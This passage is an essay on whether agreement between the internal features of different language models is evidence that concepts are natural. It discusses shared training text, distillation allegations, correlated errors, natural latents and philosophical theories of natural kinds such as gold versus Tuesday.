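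### Shared text, shared design and copied answers

Only 10 of the 91 pairs of models in the study come from the same family, but all the models are transformers that learned to predict the next token. Their training text probably also overlaps. *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) notes that GPT, Llama, PaLM, Phi and Jamba models all learned from parts of Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages. GPT, Llama and PaLM also learned from Wikipedia and collections of books.

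Among pairs of small models trained on datasets with anywhere from none to all of their items in common, CKA generally rose with the overlap, in both image classifiers and language models. In another experiment, pairs of networks saw identical pictures of coloured shapes and digits but learned to name different properties. Their CKA rose as the labels became more alike, so a shared task matters even when the data stay the same. The two models in each pair had the same architecture, so differences in width can't explain these trends.

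Even when their training documents did not overlap, both language models in a pair learned from the same kind of text, such as Shakespeare or simple stories. The experiment therefore measures the effect of sharing documents, but not how much of the models' similarity comes from sharing a language and a culture.

Models can also learn from one another's outputs, which is called distillation. The most detailed allegations of distillation are in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI. The three US agencies accuse six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They say, for example, that Moonshot used output from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

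The advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled by mid-2025, which is puzzling because Anthropic didn't release it until that September. China's foreign ministry dismissed the accusations as smears (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). Two months earlier, researchers had said that similar claims about Kimi K3 lacked evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

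China's commerce ministry also called the accusations groundless, but it described distillation as a common practice that US companies use themselves. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying that some US companies had disclosed distilling many Chinese models. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes American developers who build products on Chinese open models.

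The models' independence doesn't depend on who copied whom or whether the copying was legal. If the ministry is right that companies everywhere distil, common sources are even more widespread than the agencies allege. The advisory matters less for the 16 models in the study than for a repeat of the study with current models, because the study's Qwen models date from 2024 and the agencies place Alibaba's distillation in late 2025.

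### Agreement in error

Few companies publish full training records, but a model's mistakes can reveal something about its sources. Two students who both write that Paris is the capital of France may both know the answer, but if both write Lyon, a common source is much more likely, because they could have given many other wrong answers.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, applied this idea to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For every pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option.

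| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | If both chose at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

On the HuggingFace questions, two models chose the same wrong option about 7 percentage points more often if they came from the same company and 8 points more often if they had the same base architecture. But two models of average accuracy that shared neither would still do so about 40% of the time. More accurate models also had more mistakes in common.

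Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that takes account of how confident the models are:

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the probability that two models choose the same option, averaged over the questions, and c_exp is what that probability would be if the models had the same accuracies but answered independently. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. By chance they would agree on 0.8² + 0.2²/3 ≈ 65% of them. If they actually agree on 75%, CAPA is about 0.28.

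Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers, to limit the effect of copying. CAPA rose strongly with accuracy. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. Preliminary results also suggest that a different architecture, such as Mamba, may not make models' mistakes much more diverse.

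Both measures assume that a mistaken but independent model picks among the wrong options at random, which probably makes the chance level too low. People who don't know the capital of Australia often say Sydney, without copying one another. If mistaken answerers choose the three wrong options with probabilities q₁, q₂ and q₃, two independent ones will agree with probability

q₁² + q₂² + q₃²

With probabilities of 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10, this comes to 0.595, almost the same as the 60% on Helm. Tempting options could therefore produce much of the agreement. Human answers to the same questions would give a better baseline, though people have often read the same myths that appear in the models' training data.

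Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 both failed roughly 3,100 of the Helm questions and chose the same wrong option on all but about four. Tempting wrong options are a much less convincing explanation for this pair. The researchers know of no publicly stated link between the two models, but it is hard to believe that there isn't one.

### What a common source can still tell us

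Even the mistake about Sydney partly reflects the world, because Sydney is larger than Canberra and people write about it more. Language models share text as a source, but the things people write about help shape that text.

A large corpus also has many authors. Sailors, insurers and poets have all written that the sea rises and falls with the tides, and they learned this by watching it rather than by reading one another. A model that learns it from their writing draws on many independent reports, so that model may be good evidence by itself, even though a second model trained on the same text adds little.

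Writers also copy one another. Thousands of pages may repeat a myth that began with one newspaper article, and a model can't easily distinguish these pages from thousands of separate observations. Recovering a pattern from word counts doesn't show that the pattern is natural, since word counts recovered both the positions of stars and the conventions of Bach's harmony. The strength of the evidence depends on how many independent sources introduced a distinction into the text, and comparing more models trained on that text can't show this.

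### Designs for more independent models

Researchers could separate the influence of the world from that of shared text by training models on sources with less and less in common.

| Training data for the two models | What agreement would make less likely | What the models would still share |
|---|---|---|
| Two halves of one corpus | That they learned from the same documents | Language, subjects and often authors |
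| Text from communities that rarely read each other | That one community's habits produced the feature | Language and general knowledge |
| Text in unrelated languages, without translations | That the feature depends on one vocabulary or grammar | Human senses, needs and interests |
| Text for one, photographs for the other | That the feature comes from habits of writing | People's choice of what to describe or photograph |
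| Text for one, automatic instrument readings for the other | That people's choice of subjects produced the feature | The researchers' choice of models and instruments |

English and Chinese would make a good pair for the third design. Western astrology sorts people by star sign, while the Chinese zodiac sorts them by the animal of their birth year. Models trained on text from before the two traditions mixed should both represent fevers, but only the English model should represent Virgos. To compare the models, researchers would need translated test passages that neither model had trained on. They could also try methods that translate between embedding models without paired examples, though these work best when the two collections of text cover similar topics.

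Using older text would also exclude most distillation, since little of the text collected before late 2022 came from chatbots. But there is much less older text, and a small corpus may not be enough for a model to learn a feature. A failed match between the English and Chinese models would therefore be informative only if two models trained on the same small corpus did match.

Training two architectures on each of two corpora would separate the effect of the text from the effect of the architecture. This would take only four models, plus a second copy of each trained from a different random seed to show how much agreement to expect when nothing else changes.

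Researchers could also measure directly how easily shared text creates agreement, by planting a made-up concept in it. They could invent two kinds of mineral, give each a consistent but arbitrary set of properties, and scatter descriptions of them through a corpus. They would then train several models on the corpus and count how many learned a feature for the distinction. That fraction would replace the 30% chance that the Bayesian example assumed a model has of learning a feature for a concept that isn't natural. Varying the number of descriptions would show how often a convention must appear in the text before every model learns it.

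## Would a shared concept be a natural one?

Suppose researchers have found the same feature in many models, and the measuring method, shared text and copying cannot explain the match. The feature would then be real in the models and useful for prediction, but its concept might still not correspond to a real division in the world. A concept's ontological weight is how strongly we should believe that it picks out something real, and not only something useful to one system. How much weight agreement between models can add depends partly on what makes a concept natural, which philosophers disagree about.

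### Gold and Tuesday

Franklin-Hall, in *Natural Kinds as Categorical Bottlenecks*, divides theories of natural kinds by whether the kinds depend on us. Realists think gold would be a natural kind even if people had evolved with quite different interests and abilities, while anti-realists think the list of natural kinds might then have been different. Both sides usually want to separate the categories of mature science from pathological ones, such as "animals born on a Tuesday".

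Gold and Tuesday are good test cases because a language model needs to handle both words, but only Tuesday depends on a calendar.

In the realism David Lewis set out in 1983, a few properties from physics, such as mass and charge, are perfectly natural. Other properties are more natural the more simply they can be defined in terms of those few.

In Richard Boyd's theory, members of a natural kind share many properties because some mechanism keeps those properties together. He called such kinds homeostatic property clusters.

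Nelson Goodman asked which words support predictions, or are "projectible". He invented the word "grue", which applies to green things examined before a certain date and to blue things not examined before then. If the date is 2100, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but only "green" gives a sensible prediction about emeralds not examined by then. Goodman explained this by people's long record of using "green" in predictions. In 1969, W. V. Quine appealed instead to an innate sense of similarity, which natural selection had shaped and science could correct. Valero's *Bare Projectibilism and Natural Kinds* goes further and equates a kind's naturalness with its projectibility.

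John Dupré, a pluralist, holds that several ways of sorting the same things can be equally real, because each picks out similarities that matter for some purpose. "Tree" can be a good category for a forester even though trees belong to many botanical families.

Ian Hacking drew attention to kinds that people make. A psychiatric diagnosis can change how patients see themselves and behave, which changes what doctors observe and eventually the diagnosis itself. In *Natural Kinds* (2007), Hacking also argued that no useful class of natural kinds exists and that "there are only relevant kinds".

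| Account | Gold | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis | Very natural: its atoms have 79 protons | Hardly natural: a definition in physical terms would have to describe a human agreement |
| Boyd | Natural: atomic structure explains its colour, density and resistance to corrosion | Natural only if laws and habits count as mechanisms |
| Goodman and Quine | Projectible: one pure sample shows how others will melt | Projectible for museum opening hours, but not for the health of animals |
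| Dupré | Real for a chemist | Perhaps real for someone who plans timetables |
| Hacking | Atoms don't respond to their classification | Exists only because people organise their lives by it |

Agreement between models is most directly evidence of projectibility, because training rewards prediction. But if Goodman is right, models learn our habits of prediction along with our words, and their agreement may show only that those habits are widespread. Agreement is less direct evidence that a concept is natural in Boyd's sense, since a feature can track a cluster without revealing the mechanism behind it. It is weaker evidence still of naturalness in Lewis's sense, because predicting text does not obviously favour concepts with short definitions in physics. If Dupré is right, disagreement between models with different purposes is not evidence against either model.

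Franklin-Hall's own theory comes closest to treating a natural concept as one that serves many kinds of learner. On this theory, natural kinds are "categorical bottlenecks", categories that agents with very different aims and abilities would all need. Gold's properties occur together, so a jeweller, an electrician and an astronomer all have reason to recognise it. Agreement is therefore good evidence of a natural kind, but only if the agents' aims and abilities are very different. Agreement among sixteen transformers is weaker evidence, because they all predict the next token and so have almost the same aim.

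### The case for realism

Mature scientific theories predict well. Convergent realists think the best explanation is that these theories are approximately true and that later ones come closer to the truth. The Platonic hypothesis rests on similar reasoning about models.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that Huh and colleagues' hypothesis doesn't specify anything representations could converge to, because it describes reality as a probability distribution over events, and a distribution isn't a representation. This objection seems answerable, since their derivation for contrastive learners does specify something they could converge to, namely vectors whose inner products match how often events occur together.

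The natural abstraction hypothesis offers a physical reason for convergence. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, divided it into three claims:

- Abstractability: for most systems, a short summary contains all the information that matters far away.
- Human compatibility: these summaries are the concepts that people use.
- Convergence: many kinds of learner end up with roughly the same summaries.

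A gear contains a huge number of atoms, but its angle of rotation is enough to predict the rest of the gearbox. Similarly, if balls bounce around in a box without losing energy, chaos soon makes their starting positions useless for prediction. The number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box stay the same, so a distant observer needs to know these quantities instead.

Wentworth also claims that natural abstractions are discrete, with no continuous range of alternatives between them. This would explain how people learn a new word from a few examples. If there were endless slightly different concepts of snow, people couldn't tell from a few examples which one a speaker meant.

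He calls the hypothesis an empirical claim that still needs testing. A summary in the discussion of his post describes a simulation in which two distant regions of a random network had 110 variables each but shared only about 3 to 10 dimensions. This result supports abstractability in that kind of network, but it isn't evidence for human compatibility, because people have no concepts for the parts of a random network.

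### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) proved conditions under which one agent is guaranteed to be able to translate a concept into another agent's terms. "Latent" here has its older statistical meaning of a hidden variable that a model uses to explain observations, and does not refer to the latents of a sparse autoencoder.

Alice and Bob each have a model of the same two observations, X₁ and X₂. Alice explains them with a hidden variable Λ_A and Bob with Λ_B. The theorem uses three conditions:

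- Agreement on observables. Both models give the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂.
- Mediation. Each hidden variable accounts for everything that connects the observations, so that for both Alice and Bob

  P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ)

- Redundancy. Either observation by itself is enough to work out Alice's variable:

  Λ_A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

If agreement and mediation hold, Alice can guarantee that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variable he uses, if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy. A variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent.

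The proof is short. Mediation means that all the information X₁ and X₂ share must pass through Bob's variable. If Alice can work out her variable from either observation alone, it is part of that shared information, so Bob's variable determines it. Conversely, Bob might use X₁ as his hidden variable, since fixing X₁ leaves nothing to connect it with X₂. Alice's variable must then be a function of X₁. Bob might also use X₂, so it must be a function of X₂ too.

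Suppose a laboratory tests two shavings from one bar of pure metal. Each test identifies the element but has a small, independent random error. "Gold" is a natural latent here because either test reveals it and nothing else connects the results. If Bob's variable is "gold, and the first reading was slightly high", Alice can still recover "gold" from it. But if Alice's variable also included the first error, she might not be able to recover it from Bob's, because Bob might have left that error out.

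The result also holds approximately. If mediation fails by ε_m bits and redundancy by ε_r bits, someone who knows Bob's variable is uncertain about Alice's by at most ε_m + 2ε_r bits. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of Carol, who flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then repeats this with the same coin. The two answers differ only if the coin is nearly fair, so ε_r is 0.058 bits. Mediation is exact, so the coin's bias determines her answer to within 0.12 bits.

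The theorem is much harder to apply to language models. It assumes that both agents divide their observations into the same X₁ and X₂, and many pairs of observations have no natural latent. Two language models' predictions also never agree exactly. In the discussion of *Natural Latents*, one author acknowledges that the guarantee can fail when agreement is only approximate, although another version of the theorem partly avoids this problem. The same author thinks that anyone trying to apply the work directly to language models is probably "very deeply confused". They had also hoped to show that a looser, probabilistic kind of natural latent always implies a strict one, but they found a fatal flaw in the proof and listed the problem as open.

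A natural latent can also be a convention. Let X₁ be today's train timetable in Paris and X₂ today's shop opening hours in Lyon, and suppose each is different on every day of the week. Either one reveals the day, and nothing else connects them once the day is fixed, so "Tuesday" meets the conditions as well as "gold" did. A commenter suggested that influential people could make an arbitrary concept natural by using it, and Wentworth agreed, because the concept would then help predict distant events. The theorem therefore explains why different learners might share a concept, but it doesn't distinguish concepts that depend on people from those that don't.

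### Successful mistakes and human filters

In 1981 Larry Laudan attacked convergent realism with a list of theories that had been successful in their time but were wrong about what exists. The list included the theories of phlogiston, a substance that burning things were supposed to release, and caloric, a fluid that was supposed to carry heat. The success of current theories may therefore not show that they are true.

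His argument also applies to models. Several networks trained on chemistry texts from 1780 would probably all learn a feature for phlogiston. The feature would help predict the texts, and it might even help predict which materials burn. Changing the architecture or the tokenizer would probably not remove it.

The philosopher John Worrall replied that scientific revolutions often discard a theory's objects but keep its mathematical structure. Augustin Fresnel, for example, thought light was a vibration in an ether. Physicists no longer believe in the ether, but they still use his equations for how much light a surface reflects. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (Culcu, 2025) defines structural realism as the view that such structures exist in nature and science discovers them. The opposing view, structural idealism, holds that people impose structures on experience to organise it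 and make predictions.

Structural realism suits the evidence from models fairly well, because alignment scores compare only relations among items. It also gives up a good deal, as phlogiston chemistry shows. Phlogiston chemists grouped burning, rusting and breathing together, and chemists still do, because all three involve oxygen. Networks trained on phlogiston texts could be right about which processes belong together but wrong about the substance that connects them.

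Another objection is that models never receive the world directly, so they are converging on the world as human instruments and theories present it. Cameras are built to suit human eyes, medical scans follow the categories of human medicine, and people write mostly about things of roughly their own size. Combining more datasets covers more of the world but doesn't remove the human choices behind the data. Different scales may also need different concepts. For instance, treating light as rays is enough to design a simple lens, but explaining interference requires treating it as waves.

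The influence of human choices is a good reason to doubt that models are approaching one complete description of reality, but it is a less convincing objection to a particular concept such as gold. Human choices can hide a distinction or make it prominent, but they can't easily produce the same false distinction in tests that work in unrelated ways. Balances, spectrometers and acids, for example, can all be used to distinguish gold from copper.

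### Convergent without being natural

A more modest proposal is that concepts could be convergent in the evolutionary sense. Sharks and dolphins independently evolved similar shapes because both needed to swim fast. Squid also swim fast, but they have no backbone and evolved a different body. Likewise, similar learners in similar environments would reliably acquire the same concepts, but a different learner in the same environment might not.

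*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) develops a related idea from an animal's Umwelt, the part of the world that it can sense and act on, given its body and goals. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet patterns on flowers but can't see red. A network's architecture, data and objective give it an Umwelt too, and two systems should have similar representations where these constraints overlap. The paper doesn't rule out universal representations, and notes that vision, touch, whiskers and echolocation can all reveal a solid obstacle.

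Their evidence comes mainly from animals, people and perception networks. It shows that systematic differences are common, but not whether any particular feature of a language model depends on the learner.

The two proposals predict the same agreement among existing models, but different results when researchers change the learner and keep the division in its environment. A natural concept should usually still appear after the change, while one that is only convergent may not.

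Agreement on ordinary examples can also be superficial. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) discusses a well-known picture of a panda that an image classifier labels as a gibbon after someone adds noise too faint for people to see. The classifier and a person could agree about thousands of normal photographs and still sort them by different properties.

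### What a shared feature is about

Alignment scores also can't show what a shared feature represents. Landau and Keren explain why with a problem about minds that the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. Suppose a brain state occurs when someone sees a dog and sometimes when they see a horse in poor light. We want to say that it represents dogs and is occasionally mistaken. But if a state represents whatever causes it, this one represents "dog or horse in poor light" and is never mistaken.

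Adding a second model doesn't show which interpretation is right, because if both models have a feature that is active for the same dogs and the same badly lit horses, their scores will be perfect either way. GPT-2's medical neuron raises the same difficulty, since it could represent medicine, the style of medical abstracts, or the presence of either.

Landau and Keren suggest that the chance similarity Gröger and colleagues measured between wide models is a practical consequence of the disjunction problem. They seem to conflate two problems. A permutation test can correct for chance similarity, but the disjunction problem would remain even if two models scored perfectly after calibration.

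In teleosemantic theories, a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and it has that function because indicating it led to success in the past. If a state's function is to help someone find dogs, its response to a horse is a mistake. Traditional versions of these theories rely on evolution, which would exclude language models.

Donald Davidson's story of Swampman tests this requirement. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance creates an exact physical copy of a person, but the copy has no evolutionary history. Nicholas Shea, whose theory Landau and Keren find useful, accepts that Swampman's states would have no settled content at first. They could acquire it as he acted, learned from the results and formed successful habits. Training might give a model's states content in the same way. Researchers would therefore need to find out which later parts of the model use a feature,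 and for what.

On this approach, if training rewarded a language model's feature only because it helped predict medical writing, the feature's function may be to indicate medical writing rather than disease. The case that a model represents disease would be stronger if the model chose laboratory tests and learned from patients' recoveries.

Lewis offered another solution. When several interpretations fit equally well, the correct one uses the most natural property, so the feature represents "dog" rather than "dog or horse in poor light". But anyone who relies on this rule has already assumed which properties are natural, so they can't then cite what the feature represents as evidence that dogs are a natural kind.

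### Features that only one model has

A feature can be causally real in a model even if no other model has it. For part of a model to represent a concept, Freiesleben requires that it be active on instances of the concept and that removing or changing it affect the role the concept plays in the model's predictions. Researchers can test both conditions in a single model. The latent that makes Qwen repeat the Communist Party's positions affects what Qwen writes whether or not Llama has a counterpart.

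An unshared feature can also mark a real distinction that weaker models miss. One example is the remainder after division by nine, which DeepSeek-V3 represented much better than the other models. Human knowledge has grown in the same way. In 1868 astronomers saw a yellow line in the Sun's spectrum that matched no known element. The line came from helium, which was a real element long before chemists isolated it on Earth in 1895.

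Bosch and colleagues dispute the "Anna Karenina" view of models, which encourages the conclusion that whatever good models don't share is error. They reply that differences between animals are often adaptations. Some migrating birds, for example, can sense the Earth's magnetic field, which is real even though most people can't feel it. Freiesleben describes image classifiers that use textures people ignore, such as one typical of sweaters, and these textures remain reliable on new pictures. He speculates that most useful predictive concepts are ones humans don't use.

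Many features found in only one model will still be accidents of training or of the dictionary researchers used to find them. Such a feature is weak evidence of a natural concept until the distinction it draws helps predict something outside the model, as the yellow line in the sun's spectrum did when chemists found helium on Earth.

### When to raise the weight, and when to lower it

Agreement between models should count as evidence that a concept is natural when the models could easily have disagreed if it weren't. To test the concept of gold, one could train one model on spectra, another on records of chemical reactions and a third on text. If all three separated gold from other metals, habits of writing couldn't explain the agreement.

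Data from instruments may not be enough to show that a concept is natural. Traffic sensors, for example, would reveal a seven-day cycle without any text, but only because human institutions make people drive differently at weekends. A stricter test is whether the division still predicts anything where nobody follows the convention. Instruments on the Moon could still distinguish gold from copper, but they would find no weekly cycle in the rocks. Concepts that fail this test, such as Tuesday, money and marriage, depend on people but can still refer to something real.

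The absence of a shared feature should lower the weight only if a capable model would probably have learned the feature and the method would probably have found it. Wentworth makes the first point with people on a tropical island, who may have no concept of snow even if snow is a natural abstraction. The probabilities from the earlier Bayesian example, 0.9 if the concept is natural and 0.3 if it isn't, can show the size of both effects. If a search finds an existing feature with probability s, a failed search multiplies the odds that the concept is natural by

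(1 − 0.9s) / (1 − 0.3s)

The table starts from even odds and adds a weak model that would seldom learn the feature in either case. All the probabilities are again illustrative.

| Model and search | Chance of finding the feature, if natural | If not natural | Belief that the concept is natural, after a failed search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable model, perfect search | 90% | 30% | 12.5% |
| Capable model, search that finds 30% of existing features | 27% | 9% | 45% |
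| Weak model, perfect search | 5% | 2% | 49% |

Only the first result should change anyone's mind much. To get close to it, researchers would need to show that the training data contained the division, that recognising it would have helped the model with its task, and that the same search finds other features of similar rarity. They could test the search directly by planting a feature and checking whether the search finds it.
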